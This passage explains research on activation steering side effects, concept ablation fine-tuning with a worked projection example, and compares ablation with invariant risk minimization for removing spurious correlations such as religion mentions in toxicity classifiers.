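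A steering vector that changes its target behaviour can also have unintended effects on other behaviours. To measure these, *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) steers three open models towards one behaviour at a time and records how all the other behaviours respond as the strength increases. Not every vector changes its own target, so the paper checks for this first. Between 47 and 52 behaviours passed in each model. A table of these effects would let a developer see, for example, whether a vector for politeness also makes a model agree with false statements.

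### Removing a concept during training

Steering usually adds a direction to a finished model. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues proposed the reverse in 2025, in a paper on concept ablation fine-tuning. They look for directions in the model's activations that stand for unwanted concepts, and remove them while fine-tuning the model on a new task. For a direction $v$, removal means

$$h'=h-\frac{h\cdot v}{v\cdot v}\,v$$

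With the vector and activation from the first example, this turns $(0,3,2)$ into $(1.2,2.4,2)$, which has no component along $(2,-1,0)$. The model cannot reduce its training error by using information along that direction, so it has to learn the task from other information.

The researchers tested this on toy tasks in which a spurious correlation held in all the training data. Ordinary fine-tuning does not favor the intended feature in such tasks, because relying on the unintended one never leads to a wrong answer during training. Removing the unwanted directions helped the models generalize as intended.

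IRM cannot solve that problem, because it needs environments in which the spurious correlation differs. If mention of the religion in the earlier invented example matched the toxicity label for 85% of comments in both environments, a model that relied on mentions could have zero penalty. It would also have a lower error than a model that relied on the wording, so IRM would select it however large the penalty weight was.

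Concept ablation doesn't require such a contrast, but someone has to find the concept inside the model and recognize it as unwanted. IRM's objective doesn't require anyone to name the spurious feature, though Adragna and colleagues did use identity labels to construct their environments. Which requirement is easier to meet depends on the case. A company with comments from many forums may have useful environments without knowing what distinguishes them, while a company with comments from only one forum may still know that its classifier shouldn't rely on religion.

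Toxic comments would be a harder test of ablation than a toy task. Removing one direction might leave other traces of identity in the activations, and might also remove information needed to recognize an attack on a group. But ablation could address a problem that IRM left in Adragna's experiment. If the classifier had switched to relying on comment length, a developer who noticed could try to find the direction for length and remove it.
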